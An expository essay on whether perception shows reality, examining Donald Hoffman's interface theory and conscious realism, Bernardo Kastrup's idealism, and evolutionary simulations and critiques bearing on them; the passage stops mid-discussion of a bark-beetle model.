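# Does perception show us reality? Donald Hoffman's conscious agents, Bernardo Kastrup's idealism, and the case against them

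## What Hoffman and Kastrup claim

Most vision scientists think that human perception is broadly accurate in normal conditions. Donald Hoffman, a cognitive scientist who spent his career at the University of California, Irvine, thinks that it is not, and that evolution explains why. He also proposes that a network of conscious agents lies behind perception. Bernardo Kastrup, a Dutch philosopher and computer scientist, defends the related view that only one mind exists and that the physical world is how its activity looks to the separate minds inside it.

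The older positions disagree about what a person sees when looking at an apple on a table. Direct realists hold that the person sees the apple itself, with no mental picture in between, and that it would still be there, round and on the table, if the person left the room. Indirect realists agree that it would still be there, but they think the person is aware of it through a representation, which the brain builds from the light reaching the eye and which may match the apple in only some respects. Many of them follow John Locke, who argued in the seventeenth century that the apple really is round but that its redness, as we experience it, is an effect of the apple on a human observer. Idealists deny that there is any non-mental apple to see. They think that whatever is there when nobody looks is itself mental, though they need not think the apple is imaginary.

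Idealists and physicalists both believe in objective reality, which in this debate means whatever exists regardless of whether a given perceiver perceives it. Physicalists, who hold that everything is physical or arises from what is physical, think this reality is physical, while idealists think it is mental.

### Veridical perception

Perception is veridical when it represents objective reality accurately, even if incompletely. Everyone agrees that perception is incomplete, since people see only a narrow band of the electromagnetic spectrum and only the near side of an opaque apple, but they disagree about what accuracy requires. Hoffman, Singh and Prakash, in *The interface theory of perception* (2015), made the question precise by treating perception as a map. The map, P, takes each state in W, the set of possible states of the world, to a percept in X, the set of percepts an organism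 can have. The question is then how much of W is preserved in X.

At a minimum, P lets an organism tell some states apart. Suppose ripeness runs from 0 (a hard green apple) to 10 (a rotten one), and an animal finds apples from 4 to 7 pleasant and all others unpleasant. The animal can tell a good apple from a bad one, but not an unripe apple from a rotten one. Its tastes also do not follow the order of ripeness, since apples at both ends of the scale taste unpleasant.

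A stricter requirement is that P preserve order or structure. Another animal might have four tastes, from sharpest to mildest, for apples with ripeness 0 to 2, 3 to 5, 6 to 8, and 9 to 10. This animal loses detail, but the order of its tastes matches the order of ripeness. Mathematicians call a map that preserves relations in this way a homomorphism. The tastes don't have to resemble ripeness, just as a longer bar on a temperature chart doesn't have to be warmer than a shorter one.

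Resemblance is the most demanding standard. It requires the percept to have the same properties as the thing perceived, so a person who sees the apple as round meets the standard if the apple is round. In the notation of Hoffman and colleagues, X is then all or part of W, and P preserves all structure. They think many scientists hold a mixed view, on which perceptions of shape and motion meet this standard but perceptions of colour and taste do not.

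An interface strategy is a way of perceiving that groups things by their payoffs rather than by the order or structure of the world. The animal with two tastes perceives this way. Hoffman and colleagues require only that an interface strategy's percepts depend on the world regularly enough for their probabilities to reflect those of world states.

Hoffman's claim goes beyond ordinary perceptual error. When someone mistakes a wax apple for a real one, the usual scientific account holds that the same vocabulary of shapes, materials and places can describe the apple correctly. Hoffman argues that the vocabulary is wrong, so no description in terms of shapes and places fits objective reality, however careful the measurements.

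### The interface theory

In *Conscious Realism and the Mind-Body Problem*, Hoffman (2008) pointed out that direct and indirect theories of perception both assume that a goal of perception is to match or approximate true properties of the physical world. He had accepted this assumption himself in a 1983 paper. The usual defence is the evolutionary argument that we see accurately because those of our ancestors who saw more accurately left more offspring.

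Hoffman argues that natural selection rewards only reproductive payoff. Payoff depends on the world, but also on the organism, its condition and what it is about to do. The same pile of dung has a high payoff for a hungry fly and none for a hungry human. Hoffman and colleagues argue that when an accurate percept would differ from one that tracks payoff, selection favours the one that tracks payoff. Their argument relies on simulations and, in later work, on the Fitness Beats Truth theorem.

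They propose that human percepts generally belong to a strict interface, in which no percept resembles objective reality and relations among percepts, such as one thing being to the left of another, do not hold there either.

Hoffman explains the idea with a computer desktop. A blue rectangular icon in the corner of the screen stands for a text file. The file itself is a pattern of voltages and magnetic fields. It is not blue or rectangular, and it is not in the corner of the computer. The icon is useful because it hides the voltages and fields. A user can delete the file by dragging the icon to the recycle bin without knowing how the computer does it, and what the user sees on the screen is nothing like what happens in the circuits. In Hoffman's view, space-time is the desktop for human beings, and physical objects are the icons.

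According to Hoffman, physics does not reveal what is behind the icons either. Physicists say that a table is mostly empty space with particles moving in it, but he regards the particles as finer detail in the same interface. He compares taking them for what is really there to looking at an icon through a magnifying glass, seeing pixels, and concluding that the pixels are the file.

The analogy shows that a guide to action can work without resembling what it represents, but it doesn't show that perception is such a guide. It is also less convincing about structure than about resemblance, since Hoffman and colleagues concede that folder icons may depict the real hierarchy of folders in the machine. They reply that the claim to test is their precise definition, not the metaphor. In another of Hoffman's examples, two friends play virtual tennis on a computer whose registers correspond to the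 positions of the ball and the racket. Nothing in the computer is yellow or round, but something in it tracks where the ball is relative to the racket. Both examples therefore seem closer to perception that preserves structure than to the strict interface Hoffman wants them to illustrate.

Hoffman is often asked why he avoids snakes and trains if they are only icons. He replies that we should take such percepts seriously but not literally. A user who has spent all morning on a file will be careful not to drag its blue icon to the bin, but won't believe that the file itself is blue. In *The Evolutionary Argument Against Reality*, a 2016 interview in Quanta Magazine, he described snakes and trains as symbols that he evolved to stay alive and would be foolish to ignore. He and his colleagues think Samuel Johnson also confused taking a percept seriously with taking it literally when he attacked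 George Berkeley, the eighteenth-century philosopher who held that for a thing to exist is for some mind to perceive it. Johnson kicked a stone and announced that he had refuted Berkeley, but on their view he had shown only that stones can hurt.

The reply is logically sound, since a thing can be dangerous without resembling our perception of it. But the resemblance may be there anyway. A critic in Scientific American granted that a dolphin's icon for a shark no doubt looks different from a human's, but insisted that sharks really exist and have a tail at one end and teeth at the other, whatever senses an animal uses to perceive them. Hoffman does not accept that agreement between observers settles such things. *Imitation and Extinction* (Hoffman 2019) uses the example of a video game. Players in New York and Montreal can agree about a red roadster because they have similar interfaces to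 the same circuits and software, even though there is no real roadster.

Two people looking at the apple on the table therefore each have their own apple, much as they might each have their own headache. They can talk about "the apple" because their experiences are alike enough. Hoffman thinks both are interacting with the same objective reality, so neither is shut in a private world, but he denies that this reality is an apple or anything like one.

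### Conscious realism

Hoffman claims that the objective reality behind the interface consists of interacting conscious agents, a view he calls conscious realism. Each agent is, roughly, a set of possible experiences and a set of possible actions linked by probabilities. In this view, a person who sees an apple is interacting with some system of these agents and represents the interaction as an apple. A human face is also an icon, but a more informative one, because a smile or a frown is a fallible clue to the experiences behind it.

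Hoffman's motive is the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why physical processes come with experience at all. Kastrup (2018) argues in *The Universe in Consciousness* that no one could deduce what the redness of an apple is like to see from mass, charge, spin or momentum. Hoffman complains that no existing theory explains how brain activity could produce the smell of a rose rather than the taste of garlic. He proposes to take experience as basic and explain the brain instead. In his view, brains are icons that conscious agents construct, and neurons, like all other icons, cause nothing. Brain activity accompanies experience because it is a simplified picture of what the agents are doing.

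Hoffman's view differs from panpsychism, which holds that consciousness is a basic feature of matter, present in all physical things or at least in some of the simplest. Hoffman does not think the apple is conscious. Similarly, a supercomputer generates the ball in the tennis example, but that does not make the ball a supercomputer.

Conscious realism does not follow from the interface theory. Hoffman himself wrote in 2008 that one could accept the interface theory and reject conscious realism. He and his colleagues later called the interface theory "metaphysically neutral", since it assumes nothing about W except that one can assign probabilities to its states. They add that it does not entail idealism, although a theorist can build it into an idealist theory. If percepts do not reveal what W is like in itself, they do not reveal whether W is conscious, so a physicalist could accept all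 the simulations and decide that objective reality is unfamiliar, unconscious stuff.

Hoffman needs a further reason to move from one theory to the other. Allan, in *Hoffman's Conscious Realism*, a critical review, identifies it as how little progress has been made on the mind-body problem. That seems right, so the case for conscious agents rests a good deal on the failures of physicalism, which evolutionary games don't address.

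In the reply where they call the interface theory neutral, Hoffman and colleagues also state that there are no mind-independent physical objects. So W can be anything except a world of physical objects. The claim that percepts *do not* resemble reality is much stronger than the claim that they *need not*, and it needs its own support. Immanuel Kant had already argued in the eighteenth century that space, like colour and taste, belongs to the way things appear and not to things in themselves.

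### Kastrup's one mind

Kastrup's position, which he calls analytic idealism, is that there is one universal consciousness and everything else is a pattern of its activity. Individual minds are dissociated parts of it, or alters, a term he takes from the psychiatry of patients who seem to have several separate centres of awareness. Matter is how this mental activity appears from an alter's point of view. A stone is what some of the universal mind's thoughts look like, while a tree, being alive, is what another alter looks like. The senses work like an instrument panel. The OPEN Foundation, a Dutch organisation concerned with psychedelic research, gives the example of a cockpit dial, which represents the strength of the wind but is not the wind itself.

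Kastrup borrows Hoffman's interface theory, including its desktop metaphor, to explain why looking at a landscape does not feel like sharing in somebody's thoughts. Both hold that perception is a useful interface and that the reality behind it is mental. But the cockpit dial, unlike a strict interface, preserves order, since the needle of a working dial moves further as the wind gets stronger. Although perceptions and the thoughts around them feel quite different, Kastrup says they must correspond, which is more than Hoffman's theory requires.

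They also disagree about how many minds there are to begin with. Hoffman starts with many agents that can combine. He told Quanta Magazine that two interacting agents satisfy the definition of a single new agent, and pointed to patients who seemed to have one consciousness but showed signs of two after surgeons cut the connection between the halves of their brains. Kastrup starts with one universal mind, so he has to explain how it could contain many separate subjects. This is called the decombination problem, and his answer is dissociation. Hoffman has to explain the reverse, how separate subjects could combine into one.

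Their arguments also start from different places. Hoffman begins with how natural selection shapes the senses. Kastrup appeals to parsimony, the principle that, other things being equal, one should prefer the theory with the fewest basic kinds of thing. A theory that needs only consciousness has fewer than one that adds matter outside consciousness. Kastrup requires the simpler theory to account for all the relevant facts, including the separateness of minds, the world they seem to share, and the close match between brain activity and experience. His argument would be unaffected even if all of Hoffman's simulations were flawed, but a physicalist solution to the hard problem would weaken both their arguments.

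### Three separate claims

Supporters and critics often argue about all of this as if it were a single thesis. It contains at least three claims:

1. Perception is tuned to fitness, so that percepts follow payoffs where payoffs and truth diverge.
2. Space-time and physical objects are not part of objective reality.
3. Objective reality is consciousness, whether in the form of many agents or of one mind.

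One can hold any of these claims without the others. A biologist may accept that natural selection tunes perception to fitness and still think that apples exist in space and that animals benefit from perceiving where the apples are. Some physicists working on quantum gravity think that space-time arises from something more basic, but they need not think that this more basic thing has experiences. One can also be an idealist without relying on evolutionary theory, as Berkeley was more than a century before Darwin published his.

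So evidence for one of the claims supports another only with further argument. Simulations are the clearest example. A programmer can have simulated animals compete for a resource and see whether their percepts come to follow payoffs. But this cannot show that resources do not exist, because the programmer put one in the simulated world.

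## Simulated evolution with a single goal

Hoffman's early evidence that selection favours payoff over accuracy comes from interface games, which are simulated contests between ways of perceiving. Each game has a few territories, each with a random amount of a resource such as food. Two players look at the territories and take one each. They have different perceptual maps, so one may see the exact amount of food in a territory where the other sees only a patch of green. Each player receives its territory's payoff, which counts as offspring.

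In *Natural selection and veridical perceptions*, Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) introduced these games to test the common assumption that more accurate perception increases fitness. They assumed an infinite population in which any two players are equally likely to meet. A strategy's share of the population grows when it earns more than average and shrinks when it earns less. In the long run, one strategy may drive the others to extinction, or several may coexist.

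### Truth against a simpler rival

The simplest game has three territories, each with 1 to 100 units of food. All amounts are equally likely, and the payoff is the amount of food. A Truth player sees the exact amounts. A Simple player sees green if a territory holds more than some threshold and red otherwise, and takes a green territory whenever it can. Mark and colleagues penalized detail in two ways. Seeing more takes time, so Simple chooses first when it meets Truth. Seeing more also takes energy, so each player loses a set amount for each bit of information. Truth uses about 20 bits to look at three territories, and Simple uses 3.

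Simple drove Truth to extinction for most thresholds. Its best threshold against Truth is 100/√3, or about 58, which balances the quality of the green territories against the risk that there are none. At that threshold, by the paper's formulas, Simple gets about 70 units against a Truth opponent, while another Truth player would get 63. Against a Simple opponent, Simple gets 59 and Truth gets 55. These figures don't subtract the energy used to gather information, so Simple wins even when gathering information takes no energy. It wins because it chooses first, and Truth's more precise perception doesn't make up for choosing second from three territories.

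In more complex worlds, where a probabilistic rule determined who chose first, Truth sometimes survived. With two unrelated resources in each territory, it could survive against the best Simple player if gathering its information used up less than about 6.8% of its expected payoff. With seven territories and four resources, the limit was 11.6% when the resources were unrelated, but only about 1% when they rose and fell together, because a Simple player could then judge all four by looking at one.

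However, Simple is not very different from Truth. Every amount Simple sees as green is larger than every amount it sees as red, so its two colours preserve the order of the amounts. Its wins show that coarse accuracy can beat fine accuracy when perceiving detail takes a lot of resources or time.

### Payoffs with a peak

In the games so far, payoffs are monotonic, meaning they always rise as the resource increases. Many real payoffs rise and then fall. A person can die of thirst from too little water or drown in too much. Mark and colleagues therefore ran a game in which the payoff followed a bell curve that peaked at 50 units.

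Three kinds of player competed. Truth again saw exact amounts. An order-preserving player had three colours for low, middle and high amounts, with the boundaries placed to earn the highest payoffs. An interface player also had three colours, but could use one colour for amounts that were far apart. It saw green near the peak, yellow a little way off on either side, and red at both extremes.

The table gives each player's average payoff against a Truth opponent. The percentages are the cost of information to Truth, as a share of its expected payoff.

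| Player | Free information | 1% cost | 10% cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 63.43 | 62.78 | 56.97 |
| Interface | 60.83 | 60.80 | 60.44 |
| Order-preserving | 58.11 | 58.08 | 57.73 |

The truth player took over when information carried little or no penalty, and the interface player took over when the penalty rose above about 4.3%. That threshold fell to 2.8% with 30 territories and to 0.5% with 30 resources.

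The comparison between the two players with three colours is more informative. Both face the same penalty, so the penalty cannot explain the gap of nearly three points between them. The interface player scores higher because it can use one colour for amounts on both sides of the peak.

Truth's defeat depends heavily on how Mark and colleagues counted energy use. When payoffs peak at a certain amount, a player that sees exact amounts also has to store what each amount is worth. Their formula counts about 20 bits for seeing at the full energy rate and 664 bits for stored payoffs at a tenth of that rate, so storage makes up more than three quarters of Truth's energy use. The interface player has most of the same knowledge built into its colours, and the formula counts almost no energy for it. If only seeing used energy, Truth could use about five times as much energy per bit before losing.

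Mark and colleagues concluded only that natural selection *can* drive truth to extinction, and they wrote that the result might be an artefact of their particular games. For example, their players could not learn, and the environment never changed. Hoffman and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2015, that veridical perceptions escape extinction only if payoffs are monotonic. The table contradicts this, since Truth won with a peaked payoff when gathering information reduced a player's score only slightly. The claim is easier to defend if it covers only perceptions of equal complexity, a limit that Hoffman has stated elsewhere.

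### A map of quantity and a map of payoff

In the 2015 article, Hoffman and colleagues classify perceptual strategies by accuracy. An omniscient realist's percepts match the whole world exactly (the 2010 paper called this naive realism), while a naive realist's exactly match part of it. A critical realist's percepts need only preserve the world's structure. A hybrid realist's percepts also preserve this structure, and some of them match the world exactly. Interface strategies need not meet any of these standards, so the class includes all the others. A strict interface strategy is one that does not preserve the world's structure.

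In their main example, amounts range from 0 to 100, the payoff is highest near 50, and players see each amount as one of four colours. Suppose the payoff peaks at 100 and falls off in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15, and each colour covers a quarter of the scale.

| Colour | Map of quantity | Average payoff | Map of payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0 to 25 | 7 | 0 to 12.5 and 87.5 to 100 | 2 |
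| Yellow | 25 to 50 | 68 | 12.5 to 25 and 75 to 87.5 | 13 |
| Green | 50 to 75 | 68 | 25 to 37.5 and 62.5 to 75 | 46 |
| Blue | 75 to 100 | 7 | 37.5 to 62.5 | 90 |

A player with the map of quantity who sees green knows that the amount is between 50 and 75, and can guess 62.5 without being far wrong. But green and yellow indicate the same payoffs, as do red and blue, so the player can use the four colours only to tell good territories from bad ones.

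A player with the payoff map who sees green cannot tell whether the amount is smallish or largish. The average of the amounts that look green is 50, which looks blue. But this player can rank territories by payoff on four levels. Given first choice of three territories, it would earn about 67 on average, compared with about 60 for the player with the quantity map.

Both maps carry two bits of information about the amount, because each divides the scale into four equally likely groups. The map of payoff also keeps some structure, since amounts that differ only slightly get the same colour or neighbouring ones. But it loses the distinction between too little and too much.

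Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Less Information Pay?*, found the same thing in a world small enough to check completely. It has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and one task is to name the left-hand digit. A map that separates 00 and 01 from 10 and 11 keeps one bit and gives a perfect score. Another map merges 00 with 10 but distinguishes the other two states, which keeps 1.5 bits but allows only 75% accuracy. When they added distinctions to a map without removing any, its best possible score rose in 90 of 135 comparisons and stayed the same in the other 45. This explains why Truth beat the interface player when information was free, since Truth makes all of the interface player's distinctions and more.

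They had meant to reproduce some of the early evolutionary simulations, but reported in November 2026 that they had found no single runnable package that would let them do so exactly. Anyone can still check the formulas for the simplest game and the published payoff tables. It is harder to check the broader claim by Hoffman and colleagues that strict interface strategies won routinely across many versions of the game, because the 2015 article reports those runs only in summary.

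### Robots that evolve their own colours

In the games above, the programmer chooses the competing maps. A genetic algorithm can instead search for maps by breeding simulated organisms and adding random mutations. Hoffman and colleagues describe one that Justin Mark adapted from a program by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. In Mitchell's version, a robot collects soda cans on a grid of 100 squares with a wall around it. The robot sees its own square and the four next to it, and its genes determine what it does for each possible view. Mitchell started with 200 robots with random genes, scored each on 100 random grids, and bred mainly from the best.

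Mark let the robots' perception evolve as well. A square could hold from 0 to 10 cans, and the payoffs for collecting them were 0, 1, 3, 6, 9, 10, 9, 6, 3, 1 and 0. A robot saw each square as red or green. Eleven extra genes each set the colour for one number of cans, so there were 2,048 possible maps from cans to colours.

After 500 generations, all the skilled robots used one of two maps. Either squares with 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans looked red and all others green, or the colours were the other way round. If all numbers of cans are equally common, a square of the better colour is worth 6.6 points on average and a square of the worse colour 0.5. An order-preserving map that split the squares into 0 to 5 cans and 6 to 10 would give averages of 4.8 and 3.8, so the colours would be little help to a robot deciding where to go.

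Hoffman and colleagues infer that truthful maps would probably never appear in more complex cases. With 30 amounts and 10 colours there are 10³⁰ possible maps, and unless selection favoured truthful ones, they could arise only by luck. But this depends on how the genes work. Mark's robots have a separate gene for each number of cans, so nothing makes 6 cans look similar to 7, and ordered maps are rare from the start. If a sensor's response grew stronger as the amount increased, ordered maps would be the easiest to evolve.

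### Disputes about accuracy

Jonathan Cohen, a philosopher at the University of California, San Diego, objects to both the definitions and the interpretation of the games. Leiter's *Evolution does not select for veridical perception* quotes a short version of his case. Cohen first objects that Hoffman's definition of veridical perception requires percepts to be identical with states of the world, a requirement nobody accepts. A photograph can accurately show that a sweater is blue without being a sweater, and a percept of a tomato does not have to be red or sit on a table to be accurate.

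Hoffman and his co-authors reply that they don't require this identity. A critical realist's map only has to preserve structure, they say, and critical realists lost too. The reply answers this complaint, since the order-preserving player in the 2010 game perceived colours, not quantities.

Cohen also argues that the winners perceive accurately. If blue reliably means a high payoff, a player that sees blue is right about the payoff. On this reading, the games compare accurate perception of payoffs with accurate perception of quantities, and the first predictably wins because payoffs decide the outcome. Cohen adds that real animals learn about payoffs by detecting colours, shapes and other features, so selection for accuracy about payoffs also favours accuracy about those features.

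Hoffman and his co-authors answer that a payoff is a relation between the world and an organism, not a state of the world, and that it disappears if the organism does. They also say that selection only requires an organism to track payoffs slightly better than its competitors do, not to track them accurately.

The first part of this answer is weak. Whether a territory would feed a particular animal depends on the animal's body, but not on whether the animal perceives the territory. Similarly, a stone can be too heavy for a particular child to lift whether or not the child perceives it. The territory's ability to feed the animal is therefore part of objective reality in the sense both sides need.

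The second part has more support. In *Evolving useful delusions*, Kaznatcheev, Montrey and Shultz (2014) simulated 500 agents playing the prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. In this game each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. The agents inherited beliefs about the payoffs and acted rationally on them, while the real payoffs decided who reproduced. When the benefit of cooperation was about four times what the cooperator gave up, most agents evolved false beliefs that made cooperation the only rational choice, and none evolved a correct picture of the game. When the benefit was only about twice as large, most agents' beliefs were roughly correct. The simulation put no penalty on accuracy in either case, so selection can favour errors about payoffs as well as errors about quantities. However,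 this result concerns beliefs about a social game more than the perception of objects.

In *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, published by the Psychonomic Society, the psychologist John Hummel criticised the four-colour example. (A q-morph is a map that preserves most but not all of the important relations in the world.) Hummel noted that the supposedly truthful player has a boundary between two colours exactly at the peak, so it cannot see the difference that matters most. If its colours moved half a bar to the right, yellow would cover the peak, and Hummel expected the player to do as well as its rival.

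Singh and Prakash, in *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, replied that equal bars give the best estimates of quantity. Moving them, they said, tunes perception to fitness at the expense of truth, as the interface theory predicts. But their own definition of a critical realist requires only that a map preserve structure. The map Hummel proposed keeps the colours in order, so it is still veridical by that definition.

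Hummel is right about the illustration, but the result still holds. With the payoffs in the table of colours, Hummel's change would raise the truthful player's average from about 60 to 63, still below the other player's 67. The 2010 game is better evidence, because Mark and colleagues had already put the order-preserving player's boundaries in the best places and that player still lost.

Hummel also accused Hoffman and colleagues of confusing perception with action, since an organism can see that 100 gallons of water is more than 50 and still choose 50. Singh and Prakash correctly answered that the games let each player act as well as its percepts allow. The order-preserving player in the 2010 game preferred its middle colour to its highest one, and it lost because it could not tell some quantities apart.

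Singh and Prakash answered the charge that they had attacked a straw man by saying that the simulations rested on an exhaustive classification of "all possible definitions" of veridical perception. The classification covers every possible map, but the simulations tried only some of them, mostly on amounts of a resource along a single scale. The classification also leaves out Cohen's definition, on which a percept is accurate if the world is as the percept represents it. Applying that definition requires deciding what a percept represents. Hoffman and his co-authors think they can avoid this by measuring information instead, but counting bits does not determine whether blue represents a quantity or a payoff.

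### What all the players get right

The programmer gives each simulated world a definite amount of food or number of cans. In these worlds, selection can favour percepts that don't track whether there is more or less of something, at least when organisms have few percepts and payoffs are highest at an intermediate quantity. These results support the claim that perception is tuned to fitness.

These simulations do not test whether space and objects belong to objective reality. Even the interface players correctly perceive three territories and know which colour belongs to each. The robots cannot tell where they are on the grid, but they correctly perceive which neighbouring square lies to the north. Since all the competitors have this knowledge, none can win by lacking it. To test Hoffman's larger claim, a simulation would need players that differ in how they divide the world into places and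 things.

Some critics also think the argument is self-refuting because it relies on organisms and resources. Hoffman and his colleagues later tried to avoid depending on particular resources by proving the Fitness Beats Truth theorem.

### Too little or too much

The vision scientist Barton Anderson objects that the games ignore what animals do to correct an imbalance. Suppose the four colours show how much salt is in an animal's body, and 50 is ideal. With the map of payoff, the animal sees red both at 5 and at 95, so it can tell that something is wrong but not whether to look for salt or for water. Hoffman and colleagues had cited the body's need to keep such things within limits as a reason not to expect accurate perception. Anderson concludes the opposite, because although the animal's preference should peak at 50, its perception should keep rising with the amount of salt so that it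 can tell too little from too much.

Hoffman and his co-authors reply that the animal can try something and notice whether its payoff improves. If eating salt turns red into yellow, the animal should eat more salt. They add that food contains too many vitamins, minerals and other substances for an animal to track each one, but it can still learn that eggs are good for it and poison ivy is not.

This shows that an animal could manage without knowing whether it needs more or less salt, but not that it would do as well as one that knew. At a salt level of 95, eating more salt as a test could be dangerous, and an animal that perceived the excess would not need the test.

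Hoffman's own view that payoffs depend partly on what the organism does also partly supports Anderson. Eating salt has a high payoff at 5 and a low one at 95, while drinking water has a low payoff at 5 and a high one at 95. A map that guides both actions has to separate 5 from 95, which restores the distinction that the payoff map lost.

The same difficulty arises when payoffs change. Hummel imagined a world in which the best amount is 50 today and 75 tomorrow. On a map of today's payoffs, 75 looks the same as 25. Singh and Prakash saw no reason why interface strategies could not adapt as quickly as truthful ones. Interface strategies could do so if the map changed, but while it stays fixed, learning can't help an animal choose between territories that look alike.

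A commenter on the blog where Leiter quoted Cohen raised a similar problem about distance. An animal may be safer if predators look closer than they are, but if food looks closer too, it will misjudge the effort needed to reach it. Berke and colleagues later simulated what happens when one perceptual system has to serve several goals.

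## Simulated evolution with several goals or a changing environment

A stick can be fuel for a fire or a weapon in a fight. Different properties matter for each use, but the stick looks the same whichever use a person has in mind. The games described so far did not model this, because each perceptual map served only one payoff function and selection could shape the percepts around a single use. Later researchers made one map serve several payoff functions, or payoffs that change over time. The animal can change how it responds to a percept, but not the percept itself.

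*Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) describes an imaginary frog that lays its eggs in slightly salty pools and eats larvae that live in fresh water. Pools that are too salty and pools that are too fresh are equally bad for the eggs, so a map of egg-laying payoffs gives both the same colour. A hungry frog with this map cannot find the fresh water. A map that picks out only the fresh pools would help the frog feed, but not lay eggs.

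The frog would not have this problem if the pools changed colour whenever it got hungry. Berke and colleagues doubt that human vision works like this. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Many psychologists infer that perception is cognitively impenetrable, meaning that goals and beliefs can direct attention but cannot otherwise change what a person sees. Some experiments seemed to show the opposite. In one, hills looked steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, but the effect vanished when other experimenters gave people a cover story for the backpacks. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that the issue is still controversial. They make their argument conditional on impenetrability, because an organism whose goals could change what it sees could switch from one interface to another.

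In *Computational evolutionary perception*, Hoffman and Singh (2012) had already asked what happens as organisms become capable of more kinds of action. An organism could evolve a separate set of percepts for each kind, but it would eventually need too many sets. Or it could evolve general-purpose percepts that serve many actions fairly well. Hoffman and Singh thought a mixture was more realistic, with a few sets of percepts that each serve a group of actions with similar payoffs.

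They also suspected that serving more payoff functions would not usually make percepts capture more of the truth. They compared a general-purpose map to a straight line fitted as closely as possible to scattered points, and they saw no reason why such a compromise among payoffs should match the world. They left the question open until someone had built detailed models.

### Eleven amounts and two colours

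Berke and colleagues built such a model. As in Justin Mark's robot simulation, a resource comes in 11 amounts, and a separate gene for each amount determines whether it looks red or green. They count a map from amounts to colours as veridical if it preserves order, which with two colours means that the red amounts are either all larger or all smaller than the green ones. Only about 1% of the possible maps do this.

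Each goal has its own payoff function, a narrow or broad hump whose peak is equally likely to fall anywhere along the scale. Berke and colleagues excluded monotonic functions because these automatically favour ordered maps.

Each run starts with 1,000 agents whose maps are random. Each agent makes 100 choices in its life. For each choice, the program picks a goal and offers between 2 and 11 different amounts. The agent is given the current goal, calculates which colour has the higher average payoff for that goal, and takes a resource of that colour. Agents then reproduce in proportion to their total payoff, and each gene in a new agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of switching colour. Berke and colleagues tested nine different numbers of goals, from 1 to 2,000, and ran the simulation 1,000 times for each. Each run lasted 1,500 generations.

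A small example shows why the number of goals matters. The first goal uses an illustrative payoff function from Berke and colleagues, which is highest when the amount is 6. The other two goals in the table use the same function shifted to peak at 3 and at 9. The payoff map shows amounts from 4 to 8 as green and the rest as red, which suits the first goal. The ordered map shows amounts from 1 to 5 as red and from 6 to 11 as green. The table gives the average payoff for each colour.

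| Best amount | Payoff map: red | Payoff map: green | Ordered map: red | Ordered map: green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 | 17.6 | 9.2 | 11.0 |
| 3 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 17.6 | 2.0 |
| 9 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 0.4 | 16.3 |

The payoff map is much better for the first goal but nearly useless for the other two, because red and green are worth almost the same under those goals. The ordered map helps only a little with the first goal but a lot with the others. An agent that could always find its preferred colour would average 15 with the ordered map and 12 with the payoff map.

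The example also shows a weakness in the comparison with a fitted line. When peaks lie all along the scale, the average of the payoff functions is fairly flat, so a map of average payoffs would be little help. Berke and colleagues point out that an animal's fitness depends on a resource's value for the goal the animal has at the time. An ordered map lets the animal work out that value from the percept and the goal.

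The most common map at the end was ordered in 8% of runs with one goal, 12% with five, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. In most of the one-goal runs where it was ordered, the payoffs happened to be higher towards one end of the scale. In the runs with 2,000 goals, 82% of all agents ended with a map that divided the scale as evenly as possible, with 5 amounts in one colour and 6 in the other. Another 11% had a map that was ordered except for the colour of a single amount at the end of the scale.

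Ordered maps won even though nearly all the starting maps were unordered and most mutations led to unordered maps. So the rarity of truthful maps, which Hoffman and colleagues stressed in 2015, does not prevent them from evolving when selection favours them, as it does here with many goals.

Needing 200 goals may seem like a lot, so Berke and colleagues also ran simulations with only two goals and varied how much the payoff functions overlapped. Ordered maps won in about 10% of runs when the functions were almost identical, in 91% when they overlapped by half, and in all runs when they overlapped by about a tenth.

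These pairs are a rather special case, though. Berke and colleagues drew them mostly from flatter humps, and two flat humps can overlap only slightly if they peak towards opposite ends of the scale, but not otherwise. Each hump is then close to monotonic, so the best map for either goal alone would probably be ordered already. This would explain how two goals could have a much larger effect than five did in the main simulations. The result for many goals is stronger evidence because the peaks in those simulations fall all along the scale.

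Berke and colleagues also concede that payoff maps could survive in an organism that perceives along more dimensions than it has goals. Colour might then serve one goal and apparent size another. This resembles the separate sets of percepts that Hoffman and Singh described. Berke and colleagues think people have far too many goals for this to work in humans. They list 17 uses for a tree branch, including a splint, a fishing pole and a drumstick, and people invent new uses that no ancestor had. They allow that the interface theory may fit a dung beetle, which perhaps has only one use for its ball of dung.

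### Beetles that combine two senses

In *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth*, Martínez (2019) objected that Hoffman's games cover only animals that act on a single cue. Some bark beetles choose a host tree by its smell and the colour of its bark, and neither cue alone shows whether the tree is suitable. Information theorists call this synergy: two signals together carry information that neither carries alone.

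In Martínez's model, a beetle chooses among three trees. The strength of a tree's odour runs from 0 to 1, and the beetle perceives it as one of four smells, which it ranks from lowest to highest. The best strength is 0.2 on dark bark and 0.8 on light bark, and payoffs fall away from each of these values in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.15. Both kinds of bark are equally common, and the beetle can tell them apart by sight.

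A beetle with an ordered map picks the lowest-ranked smell on dark bark and the highest-ranked on light bark. Martínez calculated that it would earn 0.66 on average, where 1 is the best possible payoff. A map that follows the payoffs for light bark and ignores dark bark earns 0.40. A map that follows both sets of payoffs, which gives strengths near 0.2 and near 0.8 the same top-ranked smell, earns 0.44. The ordered map had the highest average payoff whenever the two payoff peaks were more than about 0.15 apart.

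The comparison favours the ordered map, however, because only the beetle with that map may choose differently on different bark, while the other two must always take their top-ranked smell. If the beetle whose map follows the payoffs for light bark could switch to its lowest-ranked smell on dark bark, it would earn about 0.63 by the same payoff curves. That smell covers every strength up to about 0.45, which includes the best trees with dark bark. Yet this map is not ordered, because its second-ranked smell covers strengths on both sides of 0.8.

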